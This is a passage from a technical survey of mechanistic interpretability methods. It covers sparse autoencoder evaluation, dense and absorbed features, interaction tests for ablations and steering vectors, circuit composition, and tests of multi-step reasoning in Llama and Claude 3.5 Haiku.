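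A similar test applies to one feature across many inputs. If a feature is supposed to matter only in French text, ablating it in English text should change nothing. The SAE usually assigns the feature a strength of zero there, so setting it to zero tests nothing. The researcher has to remove the feature's direction from the model's activation, which can reveal that the model uses the direction even where the SAE does not detect the feature.

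Weak activations need their own test because researchers usually describe a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that small activations often don't seem interpretable. They could be interference that the model ignores, or the feature may do more than its description covers. Grouping tokens by how strongly the feature activates and ablating it separately in each group would distinguish the two. Suppose a feature is strongly active on 0.1% of tokens, where ablating it changes the logit difference by 0.5, and weakly active on another 5%, where the change is 0.02. Across all tokens, the weak activations have twice the total effect of the strong ones. If the threshold $\tau$ for a change that matters is 0.1, the feature counts as sparse, but with a threshold of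 0.01 it matters on 5.1% of tokens.

All of these scores need a comparison with an SAE that could not have learned the model's features.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs 3,200 features and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

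When all features were equally common, three SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3, while a fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, some features were active on 6% of samples and others on fewer than one in 100,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. The recovered features were almost entirely the most common ones.

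High explained variance and low recovery are compatible in this experiment because the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations. An SAE that learns only those features can explain much of the variance while missing nearly every rare feature, and the feature a safety researcher is looking for may be a rare one.

The artificial data also had more active features per dimension than real SAEs assume. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the estimated interference is 0.45, compared with 0.26 for an L0 of 160 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. But this crowding can't fully explain the failures, because TopK solved the version in which all features were equally common. TopK also performed best on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

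For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, the team trained SAEs with parts that could not learn. One kind had a decoder fixed at random directions. In another, the decoder could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third had a fixed random encoder, so that only the thresholds and the decoder could learn. They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three standard tests:

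- *Interpretability*: a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, then another uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate it. Guessing scores 0.5.
- *Sparse probing*: a classifier has to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a single feature.
- *Causal editing*: swapping features between "Paris" and "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French. The score averages the intended change and the absence of other changes.

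The best partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline produced all of these near-ties, as the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
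| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs did significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. So training helps, though often only a little. In some of the editing ties, both sides failed. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53, while an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5.

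The baseline with the best editing score is less random than it sounds. A vector that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting vector can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting vector. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder could still turn substantially towards meaningful directions. When the team raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. Both decoder baselines also had encoders that could learn freely, and the encoder determines which texts activate a feature, so their interpretable features may reflect real learning. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

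Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and the evidence fits that reading. An interpretability score of 0.90 means little if a partly random dictionary scores 0.87. They recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE and reporting the gap between the SAE and each baseline on every test.

The most relevant result for sparsity is that learned directions explain 85% of the variance and fixed random ones 57% with the same number of active features, even though the random ones had the same overall covariance as real activations. Real activations therefore suit some sparse dictionaries much better than others. A sharper test would train a second SAE on artificial vectors with the same covariance but no other structure. If it reconstructed those vectors as well as the first SAE reconstructs real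 activations, the good fit would come from the covariance and not from sparse features.

### Features that are active on much of the text

Even though training penalises active features, SAEs typically contain some that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These dense features are counterexamples to the strong version of sparsity if they are real, but they are not evidence about the model if they are a by-product of SAE training.

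Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied the dense features (those active on more than 10% of tokens) of an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions these features span from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not reduce the number of dense features in this way, and training for longer didn't make them go away. So the dense features depend on particular directions in the model's activations and would not appear in an SAE trained on just any data.

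Many of the SAE features that are active on a large share of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. SAE feature activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, and at least one of the two may be active on almost every token. Treating such a pair as one signed feature shows more accurately how often the model uses it.

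Sun and colleagues identified what several kinds of dense feature do. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant to nearly every prediction. Others raise or lower the logits of all tokens that begin with a certain letter. A third kind lies in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. Ablating some features of this third kind changed the entropy of the model's predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) much more than ablating any of 50 random features typically did. The effect shrank when the researchers held the final normalisation fixed, so the model seems to use these directions to adjust its confidence through the normalisation.

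Another group of dense features, in the middle layers, seems to change meaning with the context. A pair of opposite features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model along such pairs and had a language model judge which topic the continuation matched. The judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when its examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A short fixed description of such a feature would be wrong in most contexts.

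These results make the strong version of sparsity hard to defend. To refute it formally, a researcher would still have to count the tokens on which ablating a dense feature changes the output by more than $\tau$.

Developers can also train dense features away. Smith and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the square of a feature's frequency. It removed most features active on more than about 10% of tokens and only slightly increased reconstruction error. Interpretability, weighted by how often each feature is active, stayed the same or improved. But if the model has a dense feature, the penalty forces the SAE to divide it among several rarer ones, much as an SAE cuts a curved feature into pieces. When a reader raised this objection, the team agreed it was plausible. A dictionary without dense features is therefore not evidence that the model has none.

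### What the dictionary leaves out or misplaces

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, called the error, has structure, possibly including dense features or features too rare for the SAE to learn. In 2024, Gurnee found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions changed a model's predictions more than adding random errors of the same length did. The same year, Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector.

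Routine tests may not reveal the information missing from SAE reconstructions. Smith and colleagues trained two linear probes to detect prompts with harmful intent, one on Gemma 2 9B's activations and the other on SAE reconstructions of those activations. The second probe scored only 0.002 lower than the first on new prompts of the same kind, but 0.048 lower on prompts from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals).

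An SAE can also learn a general feature that fails to activate on some inputs where it applies. Suppose a model represents a text about dogs as the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction. An SAE could use two active features, or it could learn a single "dog" feature whose direction includes "animal". The reconstruction is the same, but the second solution needs one fewer active feature, so training favours it. The "animal" feature is then active for cats and horses but not for dogs. This is called **absorption** because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

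Absorption makes general features look sparser than they are. It can also make ablation results misleading, since removing the "animal" feature has no effect on texts about dogs even if the model uses the fact that a dog is an animal. To detect absorption, a researcher can train a linear probe for the general concept and look for inputs where the probe detects the concept but the SAE feature is inactive.

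The sparsity setting can distort the features. If "bread" and "butter" usually occur together and an SAE has room for only one feature, it may learn a single "bread and butter" feature and be unable to describe bread alone very well. In 2025, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an SAE with the wrong L0 (the average number of features active at once) learns the wrong features. Minimizing reconstruction error doesn't reveal the right setting, because the error generally falls as more features become active. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) reports this pattern in several language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of how selectively the features responded to meaning hardly changed as reconstruction improved. A DeepSeek model needed moderately more active features before they became selective, so the right setting also varies between models. It makes sense to train SAEs at several settings and rely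 most on the features that appear in all of them.

### Comparisons with simple probes

If SAE features match the concepts that a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them should need less data and cope better with unfamiliar inputs than one built on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from finding the phrase "living room" to recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations.

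To avoid favouring SAEs by choosing the best one after the fact, the team picked whichever method did best on validation data for each task, then measured whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved results on test data. With plenty of data, they picked the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered average performance. SAEs also gave no average improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. Logistic regression did at least as well as the SAE classifiers when some labels were wrong, and did better on average when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example by being in another language.

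Smith and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent. A linear probe on the activations scored at least 0.999 out of 1, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Single SAE features did much worse. Classifiers with about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team gave SAE research a lower priority, citing these results and other failures in steering models and removing knowledge from them.

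In an online discussion of that decision, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not win this comparison. The experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. A concept such as harmful intent may also depend partly on the labellers' judgement, in which case the model might not have a single feature for it. Marks thinks it would be fairer to let people read the features' descriptions and exclude irrelevant features. A member of the team replied that the decision rested on many results, and that such a large gap still suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

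On sparsity, Marks's objection is a good one. A linear probe can combine thousands of coordinates, so its success shows that harmful intent can be read linearly, but not whether the model builds it from few features or many. The comparison between probes and SAEs is more informative about whether SAEs are useful. Someone who already has labelled examples of a concept has little reason to train an SAE to detect it.

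Defenders of SAEs mostly accept this and point to other uses. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results concern concepts that researchers specify in advance, while SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. For example, Smith and colleagues noticed through an SAE feature for question marks that only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions, so a classifier could have separated the classes by punctuation. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. SAEs may still save time in this kind of search, but there is little evidence that they find things simpler methods would miss.

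### Whether different SAEs find the same features

Finding the same features with different SAEs would be a more direct argument that features are sparse. Earlier work mostly suggested that this doesn't happen. SAEs that differed only in their random starting point learned different features, and general features in small dictionaries split into more specific ones in larger dictionaries.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that sparse features should produce a more stable pattern. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed set, and that inputs combine these features in enough different ways. Under these assumptions, they prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the features, but close to the best for its size, recovers the most common ones. Larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones if the sparsity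 setting is suitable.

They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two models that turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger dictionary. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't require sparsity, the overlap was mostly zero and never more than 15%. Some general features disappeared in mid-sized dictionaries and returned in the largest ones, as the theory predicts. Splitting and absorption may therefore be partly due to dictionary size.

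This is the best evidence so far that SAEs find something more stable than their training settings. It also fits Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on artificial data with unequal feature frequencies, where SAEs recovered the common features first. It fits their other experiment less well, since three SAE designs found almost nothing when all features were equally common. The theory assumes that training gets close to the best possible dictionary, which may not have happened with those three designs.

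Peng and colleagues compared features with one another but did not test how they affect a model's outputs. A feature could recur in every dictionary because its topic is common in the training text, even if later layers never use it. To test whether stability is a sign that a language model relies on a feature, researchers could ablate the recurring features and compare the effect with that of ablating equally common features that don't recur.

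## Testing whether the effects of parts combine predictably

Tests of locality and sparsity produce a list of heads, neurons or features, each with its own measured effect. If the model is compositional, a researcher should be able to use those separate effects to predict what happens when several parts change at once. The simplest test is to change the parts together and compare the result with the prediction.

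### Interactions and factorial designs

Let $\Delta_i B$ be the change in an observable $B$ from one intervention, and $\Delta_{ij} B$ the change from two made together. Their **interaction** is

$$I_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} B - \Delta_i B - \Delta_j B.$$

An interaction of zero means that the effects add. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3 and a researcher ablates two parts. In these invented cases, the effects are drops in the logit difference:

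| How the parts work | Without the first | Without the second | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes its own share | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| The second needs the first's output | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Either can do the job alone | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |

The backup heads in GPT-2 small resemble the last row. Researchers use "redundancy" for both positive and negative interactions. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, ablated attention heads and selected MLP neurons in AlphaMed-8B. The separate effects summed to about 7.6, and the joint effect was 1.8 smaller than that sum. The paper interprets this as overlap between the heads and the neurons, but the interaction would also be negative if one part needed the other's output. The result is also a single measurement that nobody has replicated.

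A full factorial design tests all $2^k$ combinations of $k$ parts, each intact or altered. The three-way interaction is what remains of three parts' joint effect after subtracting their single effects and pairwise interactions. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, but only 56 of these are needed to test the intact model, each single change and each pair. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 45 pairs among ten heads from the IOI circuit. Duplicate token heads and induction heads could most easily stand in for each other, while induction heads and S-inhibition heads worked together most. This fits the circuit Wang and colleagues described, in which duplicate token heads and induction heads supply the same information by different routes and S-inhibition heads use it. Three heads had almost no effect when ablated alone but mattered in pairs.

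A design with only two settings per part tests each part at only one intervention strength. Ernst and colleagues varied the strength of interventions on pairs of neurons in different layers of Llama 3.2 3B. The right answer's logit was highest when the two strengths differed, which they interpret as an interaction, but two neurons with independent effects could also have different best strengths. The clearer sign of an interaction is that the best strength for one neuron changes with the strength of the other.

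### Rules other than addition

Parts can combine predictably even when their effects are not additive. In the table's second row, the rule "removing either part removes everything" predicts the joint result exactly. But the researcher has to choose the rule before seeing the combinations that will test it.

*Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) proves that if an outcome is a sum of separate contributions, single-variable interventions and some observational data are enough to determine the effect of intervening on several variables together. The proof assumes this additivity, so researchers still have to run some joint interventions to test it.

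*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) fitted a cubic formula with an interaction term only to the results of patching S-inhibition heads and a name mover separately. When the formula was used to predict the results of patching them together, its $R^2$ was −439, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A formula with only additive terms reached 0.70. Single patches contain almost no information about the interaction, so the interaction term mostly fitted noise.

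The same paper describes a more accurate rule, which adds the name mover's own effect to the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads while the name mover is held fixed. The sum is close to the true joint effect. Adding the two ordinary patching effects counts part of the change twice, because patching the S-inhibition heads also changes the name mover, which recomputes its output from theirs.

### The scale can decide the verdict

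Suppose a model assigns probability 0.50 to each of two answers, and each of two interventions adds 2 to the log-odds of the first answer. Either intervention alone raises that answer's probability to 0.88, and both together raise it to 0.98. The effects add exactly in log-odds, but adding them in probability gives 0.50 + 0.38 + 0.38 = 1.26, which is impossible, so the interaction in probability is 0.98 − 1.26 = −0.28.

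A logit difference is not always the right scale either. If each of two interventions halves the refusal rate, together they might reduce it from 40% to 10%. These effects add on a logarithmic scale but not in percentage points. A researcher who tries several scales and reports the one with the smallest interaction has chosen the rule for combining effects after seeing the data.

No rescaling that preserves the order of the values can make effects add if an intervention raises the observable by itself but lowers it once another intervention is in place. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) probably contains a case of this in a small transformer for particle physics. Ablating two first-layer heads separately lowered the logit difference by a total of 2.24, so at least one of the drops was 1.12 or more. Ablating both together lowered it by only 0.73. If each ablation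 lowered the logit difference by itself, then one of them raised it when the other head was already ablated.

The choice of measure also matters for longer outputs. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) put two kinds of cue about the user into a prompt and measured how far the response shifted from a neutral one. The joint shift was 28–38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts, but a stricter test for effects larger than the sum found almost no interaction. If the measure behaves like a length, geometry could explain much of the shortfall. Two perpendicular shifts of length 1 add exactly as vectors, but their sum has length 1.41, 29% less than 2.

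### A case where addition nearly works

Language models tend to repeat tokens from earlier in the prompt, even irrelevant ones. Researchers call this contextual entrainment. For example, the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" makes "Tokyo" more likely as the next token. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) looked for attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose ablation reduces this effect, using 19 kinds of relation, such as country and capital, grouped into four families.

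Each relation had three separate sets of heads: a global set found by searching across all the relations, a set for the relation's family, and a set for that relation alone. The sets were ablated in different combinations to measure how far the right answer's logit rose relative to the distractor's. A regression with only additive terms explained 57.2% of the variance. Adding every interaction term raised this to 57.8%, and the two regressions' predictions had a correlation of 0.995. The gain was similarly small in Mistral 7B (52.3% to 52.8%) and Qwen2.5 7B (55.3% to 56.0%).

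But explained variance makes the interactions look smaller than they are. The regression with interaction terms gives these increases for Llama:

| Sets ablated | Sum of the separate increases | Increase together |
|---|---|---|
| Global and family | 3.23 | 3.65 |
| Global and relation | 3.38 | 3.80 |
| Family and relation | 1.62 | 1.71 |
| All three | 4.11 | 5.12 |

Ablating all three sets had 25% more effect than the sum of their separate effects. Accounting for this excess adds little to the explained variance, because most of the variance the sets can explain comes from the global set's large effect. The additive regression also used data from the joint ablations, so its estimates of the separate effects could shift to fit them. Adding the separate effects is therefore good enough to predict which combination will work best here, but it would fail a test that allows 10% error in the size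 of the joint effect.

### Interaction terms inside activations

The same arithmetic applies to activations, with changes to the input in place of ablations. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts containing the start and end dates of an event, such as January 13 and March 13, and the start date of a second period of the same length, such as May 13. The model had to name the month in which the second period ends, in this case July. Its first choice was right 62% of the time, and the right month was among its top three choices 85% of the time.

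Call the three months in the prompt $A$, $B$ and $C$. The team varied them independently and split the activation at the last token into

$$\phi(A,B,C) = \mu + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_{AB} + h_{BC} + h_{CA} + h_{ABC}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all prompts, and $h_A$ is the average for a given first month minus $\mu$. The term $h_{AB}$ is what remains of the average for a given pair of months after subtracting $\mu$, $h_A$ and $h_B$. The last term, $h_{ABC}$, contains everything the others leave out. If the model kept only a separate record of each month, all four interaction terms would be zero.

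They were not zero, and the model relied on two of them. Removing $h_{AB}$ sharply lowered accuracy around layers 15 to 17 of 32 (numbered from 0), and removing $h_{ABC}$ did so from about layer 18. Both $h_{BC}$ and $h_{CA}$ were neatly organised by the interval between their two months, but removing either made little difference at any layer, so a clear geometric pattern does not guarantee that the model uses a term.

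The two important terms correspond to quantities in the calculation. $h_{AB}$ depends mostly on the interval from January to March, and from layer 18 $h_{ABC}$ depends mostly on the answer. Changing the part of $h_{AB}$ that encodes the interval shifted the model's answer towards the correspondingly later month. Interval terms from prompts about hours also worked in prompts about months. So the activations are not a sum of the parts' separate effects, but a different rule, adding the interval to the third month, predicts the effect of the intervention. Large interaction terms are compatible with compositionality if a known rule explains them.

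From layer 18, keeping only $\mu$ and $h_{ABC}$ gave higher accuracy than leaving the activation unchanged. Arora, Liu and colleagues suggest that the other terms may interfere with the last few layers. The method's main drawback is the number of prompts it needs, since three months require $12^3 = 1{,}728$ combinations and a fourth would require 20,736. The team found the same general pattern in other model families, but only tested concepts that run in a cycle.

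### Several steering vectors at once

People often want to steer two traits together, such as making a model warmer but less sycophantic. When the two steering vectors overlap, each also affects the other trait. This does not necessarily mean the vectors interact, because in the linear approximation, adding $\alpha v_1 + \beta v_2$ changes a trait's measure $B$ by $\alpha \nabla B^\top v_1 + \beta \nabla B^\top v_2$, whatever the angle between the vectors. The side effects add, so a researcher can predict them by testing each vector on both traits.

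An experiment with warmth and sycophancy by Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, allows a check. The figures show how often the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer to a two-choice question, and the fourth row is the sum of the separate effects:

| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
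| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, predicted by addition | 45.5% | 31.0% |
| Both, measured | 51.5% | 30.0% |

Steering both traits at once made the model much less warm. Adding the effects of steering each trait separately predicts this drop to within about 1 percentage point. The vector against sycophancy removed most of the warmth by itself. For sycophancy, the prediction was off by 6 points, so the two effects may interact modestly.

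Ogasawara and colleagues tried to separate the traits by converting activations to coordinates in which each steering vector has its own axis. This raised the share of warm answers to 42%, still well below the 61.5% without steering. Moving along one of the new axes and converting back is the same as adding the original vector, so the conversion alone can't explain the improvement. It presumably comes from a change in how far the method moves activations along each axis.

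The new coordinates matter more when the method sets a trait to a chosen level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. With overlapping vectors, setting the second trait partly undoes the first, and the new coordinates allow both to be set at once. The team tested this on pairs of strongly overlapping traits, mostly in Llama 2 7B Chat. They measured how much a trait's score varied with the strength of the other trait's steering:

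- With plain addition, the variation was 1.51 on average.
- When they set the traits one after the other, it was 0.98 for the trait they set first and 0.36 for the one they set second.
- When they set both at once in the new coordinates, it was 0.83 for either trait.

Orthogonalising therefore removes the effect of order, but average interference is no lower than when the traits are set in turn. Setting levels also produced most of the increase in how far a trait could be steered, since it roughly doubled the range before any orthogonalising.

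Adding more steering vectors at once usually improves each trait less. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.2 3B with tones such as "concise" and "empathetic". Plain addition raised the judged score for a tone by 1.95 points out of 10 when steering one tone, but the average increase per tone fell to 0.66 with two tones and 0.27 with three. A method that rotates activations within the space spanned by all the tones' vectors did better, but its improvement also fell, from 2.31 to 0.88 to 0.57.

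These figures are an imperfect measure of how the vectors interact. For plain addition, the researchers chose the largest strength that kept the text coherent for each combination, so each vector may have been added at a lower strength in larger combinations. The average unsteered score also rose from 3.80 for one tone to 5.22 for three, although every tone appeared equally often in each condition, so scores for different numbers of tones may not be comparable. A factorial test would keep each vector's strength fixed and score every tone in every condition.

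### Which property belongs to which object

A plain sum of word vectors is the same for "dog bites man" as for "man bites dog", just as it is the same for "a red circle and a blue square" as for "a blue circle and a red square". Keeping track of which property belongs to which object is known as the binding problem. To test whether a model's activations contain this information, a researcher can train a probe on them to tell such pairs apart, with every colour and shape equally common in both classes. If the activations contain only the sum, no probe of any kind can do better than chance.

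In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas explain how a network could solve the problem and still use addition. To represent a duck sitting on a capybara, it could transform the two vectors differently before adding them:

$$r = A x_{\text{duck}} + B x_{\text{capybara}}.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ act as slots for the animal on top and the animal below. Suppose the duck is $(1, 0)$, the capybara is $(0, 1)$, $A$ writes into the first two coordinates of $r$, and $B$ writes into the last two. A duck on a capybara is then $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, and a capybara on a duck is $(0, 1, 1, 0)$. The slots do not need separate coordinates. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations of a large space, the transformed vectors are nearly orthogonal, so a later layer can still read them, with somewhat more interference because there are more features.

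This arrangement would complicate the search for features, because an SAE would probably find a separate "duck" direction for each slot. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A probe might use one duplicate while the model's behaviour depends more on another, which would also help explain why good probes can be poor steering vectors. Their argument shows only that language models could work this way, not how often they do. A useful experiment would swap the contents of the two slots and check whether the model changes its answer about which animal is on top.

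### Recombining subnetworks

If a network solves subtasks in separate parts, a researcher should be able to isolate one part and to remove it without harming the others. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tested both predictions on networks trained to pick the odd one out of four images. In one task, three images showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. The researchers searched for a subset of weights that could judge "inside" but not "touching". Deleting those weights should leave a network that can judge "touching" but not "inside".

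Both results mostly came out as expected in two types of image network and in BERT-Small, a small language model tested on grammatical agreement. But in image networks trained on whether shapes touch and how many there are, the weights for touching formed a compact subnetwork, while those for number were more spread out. Three of the results were also no stronger than in networks with random weights, so the search may have created the apparent separation in those cases. Starting from a pretrained model made the separation more consistent for language but not for images.

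Parts found separately may not work together. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), a circuit for reversing a string was 96% accurate at that task and a circuit for swapping its ends was 27% accurate. Combining the two circuits gave an accuracy of only 45%, so the second interfered with the first. On a third task, shifting the string, the combined circuit was 33% accurate, which was better than either circuit alone. This is some evidence that circuits can be recombined, but 33% is far from a working solution.

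*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tests the conjecture that merging the circuits for subtraction and multiplication gives roughly the circuit for problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. One test measures how similar the merged circuit is to the circuit for the full problem. Similarity alone can't show whether the merged circuit would solve the problem. Testing that directly would require running the merged circuit.

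According to *CircuitTree* (2026), existing studies combined at most a handful of circuits and judged success by whether the result could still do the original tasks. The paper's combination of circuits transcribes English consonant-vowel syllables. None of the individual circuits was trained to do this, and the merging procedure did not optimise for it, so it is better evidence of composition than retaining the original tasks.

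### A formal definition

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to define when an explanation by parts succeeds. Their framework separates a model's structure (its components and how they connect) from the functions those components compute. An explanation based on the structure must agree with one based on the functions. This rules out labelling an attention head "copies names" because of its place in a diagram if its outputs show that it does something else.

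They also require the explanation of each component $f$ to be detailed enough to reconstruct its function. If $F_f$ is the real function and $\hat F_f$ the reconstruction, the condition is

$$d(F_f, \hat F_f) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every component } f,$$

where $d$ measures the error on inputs chosen by the researcher. Gauderis and colleagues argue that explaining every part this well also recovers the behaviour of the whole. With no error at all, that is true. With a positive tolerance, small errors can grow as they pass from one component to the next. If ten components run in sequence and each later one doubles any error it receives, an error of 0.01 in the first becomes 5.12 at the end. A researcher therefore has to test the assembled explanation as well as its parts.

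Many explanations could pass, so the best one under the framework is the one with the shortest total description. This total includes the connections, the components' functions and the effort of translating those functions into terms people understand. Splitting a component into simpler ones is worthwhile only if it shortens the description by more than the extra connections and translation lengthen it. Gauderis and colleagues report no experiments. The effort of translation also depends on the reader, so two researchers could disagree about which of two faithful explanations is simpler.

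## Testing whether multi-step answers are computed in steps

In the date prompts of the previous section, Llama had to work out an interval that the text never stated. Questions that join two facts also have an unstated middle step, such as Texas in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model that works compositionally would find Texas and then Austin within a single pass through its layers, without writing "Texas" down. A right answer doesn't show that the model took both steps, because it may have learned to associate Dallas and "capital" directly with Austin.

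### What each mechanism predicts

The most informative test is an interchange intervention that swaps Texas for California inside the model but leaves "Dallas" in the prompt.

| Mechanism | Texas swapped for California | Texas removed |
|---|---|---|
| A chain through Texas | "Sacramento" | Another capital, or no clear answer |
| A stored shortcut from Dallas to Austin | "Austin", even if a probe can read "Texas" | "Austin" |
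| Both in parallel | Depends on which contributes more | A weaker preference for "Austin" |

The last row calls for measuring the logits as well as the top answer. Let $B$ be the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento", with $c$ coming from the chain and $s$ from the shortcut. Suppose that the two contributions add, and that California favours Sacramento as strongly as Texas favours Austin. The swap then reverses only the chain's contribution, so

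$$B = c + s, \qquad B_{\text{swap}} = s - c, \qquad \frac{c}{c+s} = \frac{B - B_{\text{swap}}}{2B}.$$

If $c = 3$ and $s = 1$, the swap changes $B$ from 4 to −2. The model then outputs "Sacramento", and by the formula the chain accounts for 75% of the preference. If $c = 1$ and $s = 3$, $B$ falls only to 2 and the model still outputs "Austin", even though the chain accounts for 25% of the preference.

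The result of a swap also depends on its strength. In the second case, inserting California at four times its natural strength would give $3 - 4 = -1$, and the model would output "Sacramento" even though its answer normally comes mostly from the shortcut. A successful swap at an exaggerated strength therefore shows that the route through the state can determine the answer, but not that it usually does.

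California features might also promote "Sacramento" whatever the question is. To check, a researcher can make the same swap in "the largest city in the state containing Dallas is". If the model computes the answer in steps, it should change from Houston to Los Angeles. If it changes to "Sacramento" instead, the swap is just promoting that word.

Finally, the swap has to happen at the right depth. If it comes too early, later layers may recompute Texas from "Dallas", and if it comes after the model has looked up the capital, it will have no effect. A failed swap at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't compute the answer in steps.

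### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this question on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found the middle step with an attribution graph, a map of how active features influence one another and the answer on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. It works as follows:

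1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to an SAE but imitates what the MLP layers compute instead of rewriting their activations. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, few of them active at a time.
2. Build a replacement model for the prompt, in which these features stand in for the MLPs. Copy the attention patterns from the original run, and add an error term for whatever the features miss.
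3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and discard the weak connections.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand, for example all those about Texas.
5. Change these groups in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

The graph contained the chain, in which "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so it supports the third row of the table, in which a chain and a shortcut run in parallel.

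Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model name things that weren't capitals. The two parts of the question therefore seem to have separate representations, as a compositional account requires.

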